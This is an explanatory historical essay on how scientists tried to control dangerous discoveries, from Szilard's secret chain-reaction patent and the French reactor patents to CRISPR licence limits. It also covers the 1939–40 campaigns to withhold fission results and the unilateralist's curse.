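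It is also much easier now than in 1939 to see that others would have raised the alarm. When Szilard drafted the letter, neither Bush's organization nor the MAUD Committee existed, and the Navy had shown little interest after Fermi's talk. Suppose Szilard thought there was an even chance that someone else would alert the government within a year, and otherwise it would take three years. He could then expect a few months of work on the letter to gain up to two years on average. That was a good reason to write it, even if the actual gain was close to nothing.

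Warnings, like discoveries, tend to come from several people at once. German officials were discussing fission in April 1939, Frisch and Peierls wrote to the British government in March 1940, and Ruzza notes that a letter from the physicist Georgy Flyorov to Stalin sped up the Soviet programme in 1942. When every major power has scientists who can raise the alarm, one more warning affects which government gets the weapon first more than it affects whether governments pursue it.

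The scientists who gave these warnings also had little control over how governments used them. Frisch and Peierls thought a bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because it would kill so many civilians, and they wanted it mainly as a threat against Germany. Time reports that Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would not have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail. He could not have known that in 1939, and if Wellerstein is right, the remark also exaggerates the effect of his signature. The American government encouraged this exaggeration. Wellerstein found that it slipped copies of the letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. He thinks it did so partly to justify the bomb, since few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary.

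## Patents as a means of controlling a dangerous invention

A patent's owner can go to court to stop other people from using the invention, which seems to give a scientist more control than a warning does. But an ordinary patent is an odd way to contain a danger, because the inventor has to publish a description good enough for other specialists to build the invention. An ordinary patent on a bomb would give every foreign government instructions for building it.

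Inventors and governments have nevertheless used patents against dangerous technologies, for four purposes.

| Purpose | How it is meant to work | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A special provision lets the government withhold the patent from the public | The applicant and the officials who handle the file |
| Veto | The owner forbids others to use the invention | Companies and researchers in countries that granted the patent; governments can usually use it anyway if they pay |
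| Official attention | The inventor claims that the invention matters for defence, so military experts examine it | Nobody |
| Licence conditions | The owner permits some uses and forbids others | Those who sign the licence |

A patent owner will find it hard to keep an invention secret and also stop others from using it, because people can't respect a patent they have never heard of, and an owner who sues has to discuss the invention in court.

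None of these measures restrains an enemy state. A patent has force only in the country that granted it, and a government at war won't give up a weapon because a foreigner holds the patent. Wellerstein found it odd when he first read of a patent on the atomic bomb, and WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* raises the question of whether the United States meant to sue the Germans. This limits how much a patent can reduce the risk. If 90% of the chance of catastrophe comes from a state that ignores patents, and a patent halves the remaining 10%, it removes only 5% of the total.

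### What Szilard claimed before anyone knew of fission

Szilard filed his first application in March 1934 and completed the chain-reaction patent, "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements", in April 1935. He proposed to release nuclear energy through a chain reaction carried by uncharged particles with about the mass of a proton, or a multiple of it. This description fits the neutron, which physicists had discovered only two years before his first application, but it also allows for heavier uncharged particles.

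He relied heavily on these relatives. In one of his examples, which Wellerstein works through on Restricted Data, a carbon nucleus absorbs two neutrons bound together and releases a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs that neutron and releases another bound pair. Each round would yield about 3.3 million electronvolts, some 330,000 times the energy from burning a molecule of TNT. But each round leads to only one more, so the reaction would never grow. Bound pairs of neutrons are also unstable.

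Szilard also suggested a reaction that would grow, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two, but that reaction consumes energy. His interest in beryllium was reasonable at the time, because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium that made beryllium appear unstable. Szilard recalled that Hans Bethe later found the error.

The rest of the patent describes a machine for using the reaction, with a source of neutrons, a heat exchanger and a turbine, but no known fuel. Szilard mentioned uranium only as a possible source of X-rays. In the March application he had named uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain a chain of ordinary neutrons, but he left that passage out of the final version. Even in that passage, he was not thinking of a nucleus splitting in two.

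Wellerstein, who thinks little of the patent's physics, concludes that it covers neither a bomb nor really a reactor. One of his readers objected that Szilard's assumption was respectable because Ernest Rutherford had proposed multiple neutrons as early as 1920. Wellerstein replied that speculating about such particles is different from seeking a monopoly on processes that depend on them. Grace gives Szilard more credit, finding in a passage quoted by AI Impacts that his amendments of June and July 1934 described the critical mass, the potential for explosives, and a tamper (a layer around the material that reflects neutrons back into it). Szilard had therefore understood some general features that any nuclear explosive would need, though he did not know of a reaction that could drive one.

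### The War Office and the Admiralty

Section 30 of the British patent law of 1907 allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the government and have it kept secret. Szilard therefore needed a government department to accept his patent. The War Office turned him down, but it let him explain his ideas to its Director of Radiological Research at Woolwich on 27 September 1935. Eleven days later its Director of Artillery, Coombes (1935), confirmed the refusal, saying there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as the department was concerned.

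In February 1936 Szilard offered the patent to the Admiralty, with a supporting letter from the physicist Frederick Lindemann, who ran the Clarendon Laboratory at Oxford. Szilard wrote that the process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", and that foreign powers might use them. The Admiralty accepted the patent, and Szilard took no payment.

Wellerstein told Grace that this was an attempt to interest officials. Military and technical experts had to review a secret patent, and Szilard hoped they would pay for research into whether the idea worked. Szilard gave a different reason. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the patent to become public. In 1957 he wrote that he had been convinced a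 working chain reaction could set off violent explosions.

Szilard gave these explanations decades later, when they reflected well on him, but his behaviour at the time supports them. By October 1935 he had already made his case to a military expert without success, yet he kept looking for a department that would keep the patent secret. In 1936 he told physicists at Cambridge that he had taken care to keep references to multiple neutrons out of published patents, because such references were either misleading or dangerous.

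Szilard also hoped that, if multiple neutrons existed and an industrial revolution followed, disinterested scientists might use the patents to gain some influence over a dangerous development. He did not regard the patents as his own property, and he wanted people such as Rutherford, Chadwick, Joliot and Fermi to decide what to do with them. He seems to have wanted secrecy, attention and a kind of veto all at once. A letter about enormous bombs would have served secrecy and attention equally well, which is probably why historians can't agree on which he intended.

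According to MIRI's summary of Grace's findings, the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor got the military's attention. The Admiralty kept the document secret until 28 September 1949, five days after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. But nobody could have used the reactions in the patent, so keeping it secret withheld nothing that would have helped Germany. Once the discovery of fission became known, physicists in several countries thought of a chain reaction without having seen the patent.

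### What the patent did achieve

Official interest would have helped Szilard, who could not find money anywhere else. He wanted to test all 92 elements one by one and thought £2,000 would be enough. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he might get it from the government in Russia, but not in England.

Szilard went on with small experiments until he had ruled out his last candidate, indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann published their evidence of fission sixteen days later. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram on the 26th.

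Wellerstein thinks the patent was useful mainly because it kept Szilard interested in the subject. When Szilard learned of fission, he already knew to ask whether each split nucleus released more than one neutron. He also had the right equipment, because in 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers had found that beryllium exposed to radium gives off slow neutrons, which are easy to tell apart from the fast neutrons that fission produces. In March 1939 he and Zinn used such a source to detect the fast neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's experiment, which had been going badly with a different source, succeeded after he borrowed theirs.

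However, this head start was short, and most of it came from the experiments rather than the patent. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently within weeks of the news of fission, and Joliot's team published its own detection of the neutrons fifteen days after Szilard and Zinn's experiment. Szilard's preparation mattered more in how he responded to the danger. He wrote to Joliot about withholding results a month before anyone in New York had detected neutrons from fission.

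The patent's failure to attract money may have been lucky. A search through every element would eventually have reached uranium. Wellerstein doubts that the search would have gone well, because Szilard was a better theorist than experimenter and was not looking for fission. But if it had succeeded in 1935 or 1936, the Admiralty could have kept only Szilard's own work secret, while laboratories in Rome, Paris and Berlin went on bombarding uranium with neutrons. Szilard was later glad that he had not begun the search in Britain, because Germany might then have had the bomb first.

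### The French claim to the reactor

Joliot's group, which had declined to withhold its results, filed for patents in France on 1 and 2 May 1939. By then its members knew which reaction they were patenting. One application described a reactor in which uranium and a moderator such as heavy water would produce useful heat. Another described ways to control the reactor, including rods that absorb neutrons, which reactors still use, and shaking the whole device, which was never adopted. The group also prepared an application for an explosive charge, in effect an atomic bomb, and France granted this patent in 1951.

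Hans von Halban, who escaped to Britain in 1940, wanted the patents to secure France equal standing with Britain and the United States in the postwar nuclear world. He and the other physicists were not trying to prevent anything.

In March 1942 Bush learned that the two reactor applications had reached the US Patent Office. According to Restricted Data, if the office granted them, it would publish the design of a reactor along with repeated warnings about catastrophic explosions. If the government contested them, it would have to discuss a secret project, perhaps in court. Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents, solved the problem with a wartime secrecy order, which suspended the applications without deciding who was right.

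The suspended claims still gave Halban something to bargain with. The British made a deal with him without telling the Americans, in breach of the two countries' wartime agreement on atomic research, and a serious diplomatic quarrel followed when the Americans found out. But an American court rejected the applications in 1959, ruling that the descriptions were too vague for a specialist to build a reactor from them. Wellerstein finds it a little unfair to judge a 1939 text by what engineers knew twenty years later. He expects that even if the French had won, the government would have declared reactors a matter of public interest and paid royalties, without letting the patent owners dictate how anyone used them.

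### The attempt to own the whole field

Bush concluded that the American government should own every invention in atomic energy before anyone else could. In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt directed that the bomb project be controlled through patents as far as possible, according to an official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organization that ran the project.

The lawyers did most of this through contracts. Under an earlier standard clause, a contractor could keep title to its inventions and license them to the government for military use. A new clause let the government alone decide who would own each invention, and the lawyers renegotiated old contracts to apply it retroactively. By the end of 1946 the project's Patent Division had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 classes and approved 2,100 of them for filing, though it had not yet filed them all. The applications went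 into a vault at the Patent Office, where nobody examined them.

Wellerstein explains in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that officials wanted the programme to stop individual scientists or contractors from using their inventions to influence atomic policy. They also worried that a private inventor or a foreigner might file first. Bush also thought that patents would make international control of atomic energy easier, according to a passage from Wellerstein's research quoted by IPBiz (2009), an intellectual property blog.

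Szilard had made some of his inventions before he worked for the government, and he tried to use his rights in the reactor to gain more say in running the project. General Groves told him to sign over the rights or leave. Szilard signed because he decided he could do nothing from outside the project. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's correspondence with him, the price of the inventions he had made before November 1940 was $15,417.60. He asked for more in the 1950s, and the Commission refused.

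Other inventors held out for longer. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done most of its basic work on plutonium before it had a government contract, so the inventors, the University of California and Bush all wanted the patents. The dispute lasted about a decade, and in 1955 each inventor received $100,000. *Slow Neutrons* recounts that Fermi also quarrelled with the government over royalties for his prewar patent on slow neutrons. Although these inventors were all paid for their patents, none of them gained the power to block the bomb.

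The programme also created security risks. The project normally divided its secrets among many people and used code names, but the patent lawyers wrote everything down in language any engineer could follow and kept it in one place. Some officials also feared that a spy could file a patent application on uranium and learn from the resulting secrecy order that the government was interested in the subject, though apparently no spy tried this.

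As far as Wellerstein can tell, the patents had basically no effect on the course of history. His article *Patenting the bomb* (2008) calls the programme an ad hoc attempt at legal control that now seems "inadequate, if not unnecessary". The programme looked more sensible in 1942, when no law dealt with atomic energy and officials did not know what Congress would do after the war. Patent law already existed, and they could apply it at once and in secret.

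Congress soon made this substitute obsolete. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the materials and plants under government control. It also barred patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and made other patents unenforceable against those uses. Since 1954 the bar has covered only inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. An inventor in Szilard's position today could not patent an atomic bomb in the United States or use a patent to stop the government from building one.

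The bar on weapons patents also has a loophole. The first atomic bombs used a switch that responded to air pressure to explode at the right height. The government obtained a patent on the switch in 1967 by describing it as suitable for any bomb dropped from an aircraft. But Wellerstein noticed that the patent's drawings show the cable harness of the plutonium bomb.

### An application meant to fail or to block

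A patent owner's veto should be more likely to work in peacetime, when the owner usually wants to stop companies and laboratories that obey courts. The biologist Stuart Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin tested this in December 1997 by applying for an American patent on embryos and animals that combine human cells with those of other species, known as chimeras. Newman had not made any and did not intend to, but American law only requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough that others could make it.

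The applicants expected to gain either way. If the patent office granted the patent, they could refuse everyone else permission to make the creatures for about twenty years. If it rejected the application because the creatures were too human, that decision would make it harder for anyone else to patent one.

The office finally rejected the application in 2004, partly because the claims covered creatures too close to human beings, and Newman did not appeal. The same year, Congress adopted Newman and Rifkin's position on ownership by barring the office from granting patents on human organisms, and it made the ban permanent in 2011.

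But refusing to grant a patent doesn't prohibit the work. It only removes the prospect of a monopoly, which matters to a company that needs to recover its investment but not much to a university laboratory with a grant. In 2017 researchers in California reported pig embryos that contained human cells, and in 2021 a Chinese and American team reported the same with monkey embryos. Newman and Rifkin may have discouraged some commercial projects, but nobody can count the projects that companies never started.

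### Licences that forbid some uses

A patent owner can allow most uses of a technology and forbid only the dangerous ones. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. When it licensed the method to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it prohibited three uses: making plants with sterile seeds, modifying tobacco for smoking, and building gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a whole wild population. Broad's commercial licences also excluded editing human embryos for pregnancy.

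A contract like this is a strong deterrent to a company such as Monsanto, which would risk losing a valuable tool for all its other work. But Monsanto had little reason to build gene drives, since a seed company wants farmers to keep buying seed, and a gene drive spreads a trait by itself. Most work on gene drives takes place in universities and charities, and Broad lets non-profit researchers use CRISPR without a commercial licence. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. Later that year He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Broad's terms did not stop him, and a Chinese criminal court later sent him to prison.

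Kevin Esvelt, one of the biologists who proposed building gene drives with CRISPR, has suggested that the owner of a patent on the drive license it only to researchers who disclose their plans before they begin. This is much less restrictive than a ban, so more researchers might accept it, and other scientists would have a chance to object in time.

Conditions in a licence are also only as secure as the patent behind it. Broad and the University of California have disputed for more than a decade who first invented the use of CRISPR in plant and animal cells. In May 2025 an American appeals court set aside a ruling in Broad's favour and sent the case back to the patent office. If an owner loses a patent, its conditions no longer bind newcomers, and a new owner need not impose the same ones. Governments can stop work without holding a patent. In August 2025 Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria,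 a research group that hopes to use gene drives against mosquitoes, to stop its work there.

### How early is too early

A patent's term usually starts when the inventor files, even if no one can use the invention yet. British patents lasted sixteen years in Szilard's time, and most countries now allow twenty. The table shows roughly when each patent would have lapsed without an extension.

| Invention | Filed | Lapse | When people used it |
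|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's chain reaction (Britain) | 1934 | 1950 or 1951 | First full-scale British nuclear power station, 1956 |
| French reactor (Britain) | 1939 | 1955 | The same |
| Human–animal chimeras (United States, if granted) | 1997 | 2017 | Pig embryos, 2017; monkey embryos, 2021 |
| CRISPR in plant and animal cells | 2012–2013 | About 2033 | Widely from 2013 |

Even if Szilard's chain reaction had worked and the Admiralty had published his patent at once, the patent would have expired before British industry had a reactor that needed a licence. The owners of the CRISPR patents filed once the method worked, so their control covers nearly the whole period in which companies have built products on it. Their control will still end in the 2030s, when gene drives may be much easier to make than they are now.

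An early application also tends to be weak, because the inventor knows too little to describe something that works, as the French found in 1959. Szilard had similar trouble with his other British patent of 1934, on making radioactive elements. When he wanted to amend its claims in 1949, the patent agents A.A. Thornton & Co. (1949) told his representative that they could find no patentable invention in it, because Joliot and his wife, Irène Curie, had already suggested in print that elements be bombarded with neutrons.

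Secrecy can delay a patent's expiry. Under the old American rules a patent ran from the date of the grant, and the government did not grant secret applications until it had declassified them. One Manhattan Project application on testing nickel for corrosion, filed in September 1945, became a patent in July 2004. The owner could not have enforced it against anyone before then.

An early patent therefore gives its owner control when the inventor can already describe a working version, few others can, and the likely users obey courts and have no good substitute. Companies often prolong this control by patenting each improvement. Someone doing this for safety would have to stay ahead of the field for decades and pay lawyers to enforce patents that earn nothing.

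## Keeping results secret: nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940

A physicist can keep a result secret by not publishing it, which requires neither a patent office nor a working device. Unlike a patent, this also works against an enemy state, because its scientists cannot read an unpublished paper. But secrecy achieves little if another laboratory publishes the same result a month later.

The argument for withholding a result has four premises:

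- The result would help somebody build the weapon.
- The rival would not soon find it alone.
- Everyone who is able to publish it will hold back.
- The rival will learn nothing from the silence.

Suppose six laboratories could publish a result that the organizers of a secrecy plan want to keep from a rival. To use invented figures, the result has an 80 per cent chance of mattering, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of missing it for long enough, each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the silence itself reveals nothing. If these chances are independent, the plan works about 23 per cent of the time. If one laboratory has only a 30 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the figure falls to about 8 per cent, and persuading that laboratory is the most useful thing the organizers can do. The attempt may still be justified at these odds, because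 delaying a paper by a few months usually does little harm.

### The campaign of 1939

Szilard had wanted a pact of this kind since 1935, when he suggested to Lindemann that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses the physicists' letters and later interviews to reconstruct what followed. The leading British physicists correctly thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and some suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents. Even those who worried most about the uses of science thought secrecy would corrupt science.

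No one thought of keeping fission secret until it was already public. On 27 January 1939 John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University, wrote in his laboratory notebook that his group had agreed to keep its confirmation of fission "rigorously quiet" because of the international implications. But Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had announced the discovery at a conference in Washington the day before (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986, *Nuclear Fission*), and a Washington newspaper put it on the front page on the 28th. The next results to protect were whether fission releases neutrons and, if so, how many.

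When Szilard proposed to Fermi that they keep such results secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a bomb was too unlikely to justify breaking with the tradition of open science. Szilard then wrote to Joliot in Paris on 2 February, explaining that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He said that physicists in New York might agree to stop publishing, and that he would cable Joliot if they did.

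Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He described his work on uranium and asked for help for a refugee colleague, but did not mention secrecy. The French now knew that they had a competitor, and they had good reason to expect him to publish. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Halban, recalled that when no cable came, they assumed Szilard's group had abandoned the idea of secrecy, so they published.

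The Columbia physicists had found the neutrons too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the majority's wish because this was a democracy. He asked the journal to delay publication.

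Then they heard of the French paper, which reported that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to withhold results too, because the Americans could read the French results while Joliot could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who took some time to decide.

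Szilard's friends used that time to recruit other physicists. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him on 31 March with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to the journals as usual, so that the date would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts so that physicists who joined could still see each other's results.

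Most of the people the organizers asked agreed. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support from Britain and expected the Royal Society and the journal *Nature* to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also observed neutrons, promised to withhold future papers. The organizers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Bohr doubted that anyone could make a bomb or keep the matter from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. He apparently did not send it immediately.

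### Joliot's refusal

Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard cabled back to argue, and Joliot answered that he had studied the question and wanted to publish now.

Joliot and his colleagues later gave several reasons, which Weart collected. They expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and they needed to be first with their discoveries to raise money for it. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially as only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group had written to them about it. They also expected that manuscripts passing between four countries would reach the Germans, who they felt sure already understood the importance of chain reactions.

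An American news service had wrongly reported that the first French paper merely confirmed a finding the Carnegie group had announced in February. The Carnegie group had seen delayed neutrons, which fission fragments emit some seconds after the split and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cited the Carnegie announcement in their reply as proof that the news was already out. Szilard explained the difference between the two findings but did not change their minds.

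Joliot's view of the bomb was sound for the only design physicists had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. Hardly anyone had considered separating a useful amount of uranium-235, and nobody had discovered plutonium. In June 1939 Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, but went ahead after making a similar judgement, that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. Nine months later he and Frisch calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235.

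After Joliot refused, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. On 22 April *Nature* published the second French paper, which estimated about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The modern value is about 2.5, so the French error made a chain reaction look easier than it is. A chain reaction needs only 29 per cent of the neutrons to split another nucleus if each fission releases 3.5, but 40 per cent if it releases 2.5. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which would require 50 per cent.

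Governments heard about the paper within days. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson warned officials, and on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgium's uranium. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which called a conference for 29 April and decided to collect all the uranium in the country. The chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive. According to Badash and colleagues, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely to fission when war broke out. The paper may also have prompted the letters that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences around this time.

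MIRI's summary of Grace's findings attributes the start of several national programmes to Joliot's publication. There is good evidence that it set them off in April 1939, but they would probably still have begun later without it. Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing this kind of experiment, which required a strong source of neutrons and some ingenuity. A German laboratory might have needed several months to repeat it, and the outbreak of war in September would have turned officials' attention to new weapons anyway. If silence had put off the German start from April to September, Germany would have lost about five months, and Britain might have lost them too. In the invented wartime example, a delay of that length would cut the rival's chance of finishing in time by about four percentage points.

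### The unilateralist's curse

The French were a small part of the group that Szilard's friends had approached, but their decision settled the matter for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects them all, and each wants only what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the action's value separately and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The person with the highest estimate then decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely that estimate is to be too high.

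In their model, the action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and N people can act, the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone then makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten, even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless.

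The same problem arises when any one member can spoil a joint effort, as with a secrecy pact. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people share their reasons, or that each allow for the possibility of being the odd one out. They do not propose requiring everyone to agree, since that would give the decision to the most cautious person. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial actions are equally likely beforehand, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated value is above 1, rather than above 0. A majority vote also helps. Five people voting on the harmful action above would approve it by mistake only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when each can act alone. Fermi accepted such a vote in New York, but nobody could hold one among scientists on both sides of the Atlantic.

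Joliot fits the model only in part. He had something to gain from publishing, whereas the people in the model care only about the common good. He also had little idea that he was the exception, because Fermi's letter suggested that the best-known physicist at Columbia meant to publish as usual. Weisskopf's cable did say that the Columbia authors had agreed to wait, but Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more credible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

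Bostrom and colleagues' example from 1939 is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed the extra neutrons himself and at first told no one. They say he single-handedly started the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues when war came. This gives him too much credit, since Thomson had already warned the government in April and the work was close to collapse before Frisch and Peierls revived it.

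A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not bear out their advice to conform. The 1939 campaign gives this objection some support. In February, nearly every physicist Szilard knew of thought results should be published as usual, and if he had strictly deferred to his colleagues, he would have dropped the subject. By early April, most of those he and his friends had approached were willing to delay publication. A majority can be a poor guide when few of its members have thought about the question, so the advice to share reasons seems safer than the advice to conform.

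### The second attempt

After September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission because their countries were at war. In the United States, papers kept appearing almost as before. Szilard asked Briggs, the head of the government's uranium committee, to act. He now realized that young physicists without a reputation give up more by not publishing than established ones do, and he suggested a fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did nothing. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

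Szilard had already started withholding results, one paper at a time. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that it absorbs very few. A reactor that runs on natural uranium has few neutrons to spare, so graphite, a form of carbon, can serve as its moderator only if it absorbs almost none. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", as Szilard remembered it. But Pegram, who had changed his mind since the previous spring, asked Fermi to withhold the figure, and Fermi did.

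In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, the common form that is no use in a bomb. Turner had worked out that neutrons should turn it, in a few steps, into a new element, now called plutonium, that would split as uranium-235 does. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied that this was official policy, though no such policy existed. Turner then asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

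On 15 June the *Physical Review* nevertheless published a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported that they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not thought about secrecy because they had not seen how their work related to fission. A pact can therefore fail even if nobody objects to it, because some members do not know which of their results are sensitive. Szilard could hardly have warned every nuclear chemist in America that this result was sensitive without spreading Turner's idea.

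Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. Breit had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee. At about the beginning of June, he had argued for censorship at a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and the Council put him in charge of a group on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His group would approve harmless papers and show the others to only a few researchers. He expected the withheld papers to appear later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

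The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Inference (2021), in a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, recounts that Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* when it discovered plutonium the following winter. Readers did not see the details until after the war.

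Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed fewer people to agree. British physicists were already withholding their results and France was collapsing, so he had to deal only with Americans, nearly all of whom sent their important papers to one journal. He also wrote as the head of an official-looking committee, while the German army was winning. Editors passed every paper to his group, which made the final decision, so it no longer mattered much whether an author was careless or had not seen why a result was important.

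Wellerstein told Grace that he considers the 1939 campaign for secrecy the most important thing Szilard did. The campaign failed, but it made physicists think about weapons and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. The government later absorbed that system into its own compulsory secrecy. Szilard and his colleagues had meant the arrangement to be temporary.

### What German physicists missed

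The results of 1939 and 1940 make it possible to compare what German physicists did with published and unpublished information.

| Result | Published? | What happened in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission (Paris, April 1939) | Yes | Scientists alerted two government departments within days |
| Size of a uranium-235 bomb (Birmingham, March 1940) | No | Nobody produced a comparable calculation |
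| Carbon's low absorption of neutrons (New York, spring 1940) | No | Physicists measured a high absorption and chose heavy water |
| Prediction of a fissionable element made from uranium-238 (Princeton, May 1940) | No | Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had a similar idea but picked the wrong element, neptunium |
| Discovery of neptunium (Berkeley, June 1940) | Yes | Physicists learned that neptunium decays into a longer-lived element, plutonium |

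The last two rows suggest that withholding Turner's paper gained little. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), the letter from Berkeley corrected von Weizsäcker's mistake. Anyone who knew the published theory of fission could then have inferred that plutonium would probably split as uranium-235 does.

Weart thought the carbon figure mattered much more, and that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg had measured carbon's absorption for the German project and got a high value. According to Weart, this value was wrong and led the Germans to give up graphite and rely on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

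Popp and colleagues, however, cite recent findings that the measurement was correct for the graphite Bothe and Jensen had, which contained more impurities than the American kind. Boron, the worst of these impurities, absorbs slow neutrons so strongly that one boron atom among about 200,000 carbon atoms doubles the absorption. On this view, the German army was right to choose heavy water. Heavy water also suited the army because the only large plant that made it was in occupied Norway, Germany did not pay for deliveries from there, and a heavy-water reactor would have been smaller and easier to fit into a cave or a submarine.

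The dates in this account are hard to reconcile. Popp and his co-authors date the army's decision to May 1940 and attribute it to Bothe and Jensen's measurement, but the report Weart cites for that measurement is from January 1941. The army may have had earlier results, or it may have relied on Heisenberg, who had already expressed doubts about carbon and its impurities. If the army chose heavy water before it had a reliable figure, the measurement may only have confirmed a choice made on other grounds.

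Secrecy could have mattered even if Bothe made no mistake. A German physicist who read that American graphite absorbed almost no neutrons would have had good reason to suspect that the German graphite was impure and to look for a way to purify it. The army may or may not have paid for that work.

Heavy water was a slow route to a bomb. The Norwegian plant at first made 10 kilograms a month, and an improved process eventually raised this to 180. The first American heavy-water reactor, which ran at 300 kilowatts, needed about 6,300 kilograms, nearly three years' output at the higher rate. Popp and colleagues' figures for plutonium production imply that such a reactor would then have taken more than seventy years to make enough for one bomb. A 100-megawatt reactor could have done it in 80 days, but Germany never came close to building one.

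### Error, cost or priority

Historians disagree about whether a better moderator would have made a difference. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, concludes that its scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. In his view, the government gave a new weapon little priority while Germany was winning, and by early 1942, when the war had turned, the army needed projects that would produce results quickly. If he is right, the carbon figure would have helped the physicists build a reactor sooner but would not have changed the decision that kept their project small.

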